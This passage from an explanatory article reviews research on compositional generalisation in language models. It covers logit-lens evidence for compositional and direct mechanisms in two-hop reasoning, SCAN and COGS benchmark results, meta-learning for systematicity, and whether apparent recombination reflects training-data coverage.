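Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined how models reach correct answers. Their main model was Llama 3 3B. They used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and ranks the tokens it would predict. If the model finds the director first, "Scorsese" should reach the top of the ranking at some middle layer, before "1942" does.

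The intermediate answer appeared in some tasks and not in others. When the model translated opposites into Spanish, the English opposite appeared first in nearly every case. When it answered questions about directors' birth years, the director almost never appeared. Adding 100 and doubling gave a mixture. In 82 per cent of all examples, there was either a clear sign of the intermediate answer or almost none, so there seem to be two distinct mechanisms, which Khandelwal and Pavlick call compositional and direct. Both can produce correct answers, and across tasks, more signs of the intermediate answer correlated only weakly with higher accuracy (r² = 0.22).

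The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in a form unlike its output. But a second decoding method gave similar results, and interventions on the intermediate answers supported the distinction.

The geometry of the embeddings predicted which mechanism the model would use. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a translation, as in word analogies, from the embedding of x to the output vector of the final answer. The better the translation fitted, the fewer signs the model showed of computing the intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers). Four other models gave similar results.

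Here, neat vectors such as the one from films to birth years tended to appear where the model treated the pair of relations as a single relation, so such a vector does not show that the model combines two relations. The fit score may also partly reflect how similar the answers are. Years have similar output vectors, so a translation can come close to all of them without identifying the right one, which is harder with Spanish words.

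The direct mechanism also matters for systematicity, because learning to go straight from films to directors' birth years doesn't help a model find directors' birthplaces, whereas a model that finds the director first can reuse that step. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore expect the compositional mechanism to generalise better, but they did not test this. Lu and colleagues predict errors from the angle between the two steps, which need not matter when a model skips the intermediate step.

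### From SCAN to meta-learning

The behavioural evidence starts with Lake and Baroni's tests of recurrent networks on the SCAN data. The networks translated over 99 per cent of commands correctly when the data were split at random between training and testing. Accuracy was about 90 per cent when "turn left" appeared in training only by itself, but just over 1 per cent at best when "jump" appeared only by itself. The best network translated about 21 per cent of commands correctly when they were longer than those in training.

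Small transformers trained only on such data have similar problems. According to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), they solve SCAN's random split but fail on longer commands and new templates. An and Du cite early transformer results on COGS, a 2020 benchmark in which the network turns English sentences into logical formulas. The transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35 per cent on new ones.

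These tests differ in how new the combinations are. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) classifies them using a scheme that Hadley proposed in the 1990s. A network is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences in which every word is in a position it also had in training. It is strongly systematic if it handles words in positions they never had in training, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a verb when it had appeared only as the subject. According to the paper, SCAN's random split probably tests only weak systematicity, while all the test cases in COGS require the strong kind.

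In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a standard network could match human systematicity when trained with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. The method gives a transformer a long series of small tasks, each with new rules for what made-up words mean. In each task, the network sees a few examples and has to interpret new combinations. Word meanings change from one task to the next, so the network cannot succeed by memorising them, and training rewards it for working out the rules from the examples.

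*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) says that meta-learning methods exceed 70 per cent accuracy on the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS. It adds that other methods come close to 100 per cent, but need extra training data or special architectures that may not work beyond these benchmarks. For example, the model in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model* reached 99.6 per cent on SCAN after training on random grammars instead, but it receives a specification of the grammar it has to apply.

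Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that Lake and Baroni's model had trouble learning rules even slightly different from those in its training tasks. They conclude that nobody has yet met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. Their result applies only to this specially trained network, not to large language models.

Even a network that passed every test might not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why systematic abilities occur together. Lake and Baroni's result suggests that the same kind of network can be systematic after one training regime and not after another. If so, the architecture alone doesn't guarantee systematicity, and an explanation has to include the training.

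### Recombination or coverage?

A correct answer to a new question can come from recombining familiar parts or from having seen something very similar. A language model trained on the web may have seen phrases like "jump twice" and even SCAN itself, which has been public since 2017. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite a 2020 finding that, on SCAN and another benchmark, pretraining a language model on ordinary text worked at least as well as using architectures designed for those benchmarks. That is a practical success, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from recombining familiar parts.

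Two-hop questions have the same problem. A page about *Cape Fear* may also give Scorsese's date of birth, and a model trained on many such pages could learn to link the film directly to the date. This would be consistent with the missing intermediate step in the film task, although nobody has traced those answers to the training data. To reduce this risk, some researchers have built two-hop tests that exclude such shortcuts.

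When a test uses invented words and random grammars, the model can't have seen the exact combination before, but it may have seen many rules of the same type. Goodale and Mascarenhas's findings suggest that Lake and Baroni's network depends on having seen similar rules, because it can combine new words by familiar kinds of rule but does poorly when the rules themselves change. In a simpler case, An and Du found that models trained only on commands with one verb did worse on long sequences than models that had also seen two verbs joined by "then". Adding commands with three or four verbs hardly helped.

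Reasoning models can also recombine concepts by writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes "the director is Martin Scorsese" has split a two-hop question into two familiar ones, so it doesn't need a single vector that combines both steps. This may be why o4-mini had a much smaller gap than GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published enough about either model to be sure, and both can also use external tools.

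Some descriptions of current models also rely on old results. *CompoST* (2025) infers from experiments with recurrent networks, convolutional networks and BERT that even large transformers still struggle with new combinations. In a 2024 survey that Khandelwal and Pavlick cite, researchers overwhelmingly agreed that existing language models did not generalise well enough to new combinations, but they answered before reasoning models were common. Newer models have since overtaken o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the gaps of 18 and 31 per cent describe the models of early 2025, not today's most capable ones.
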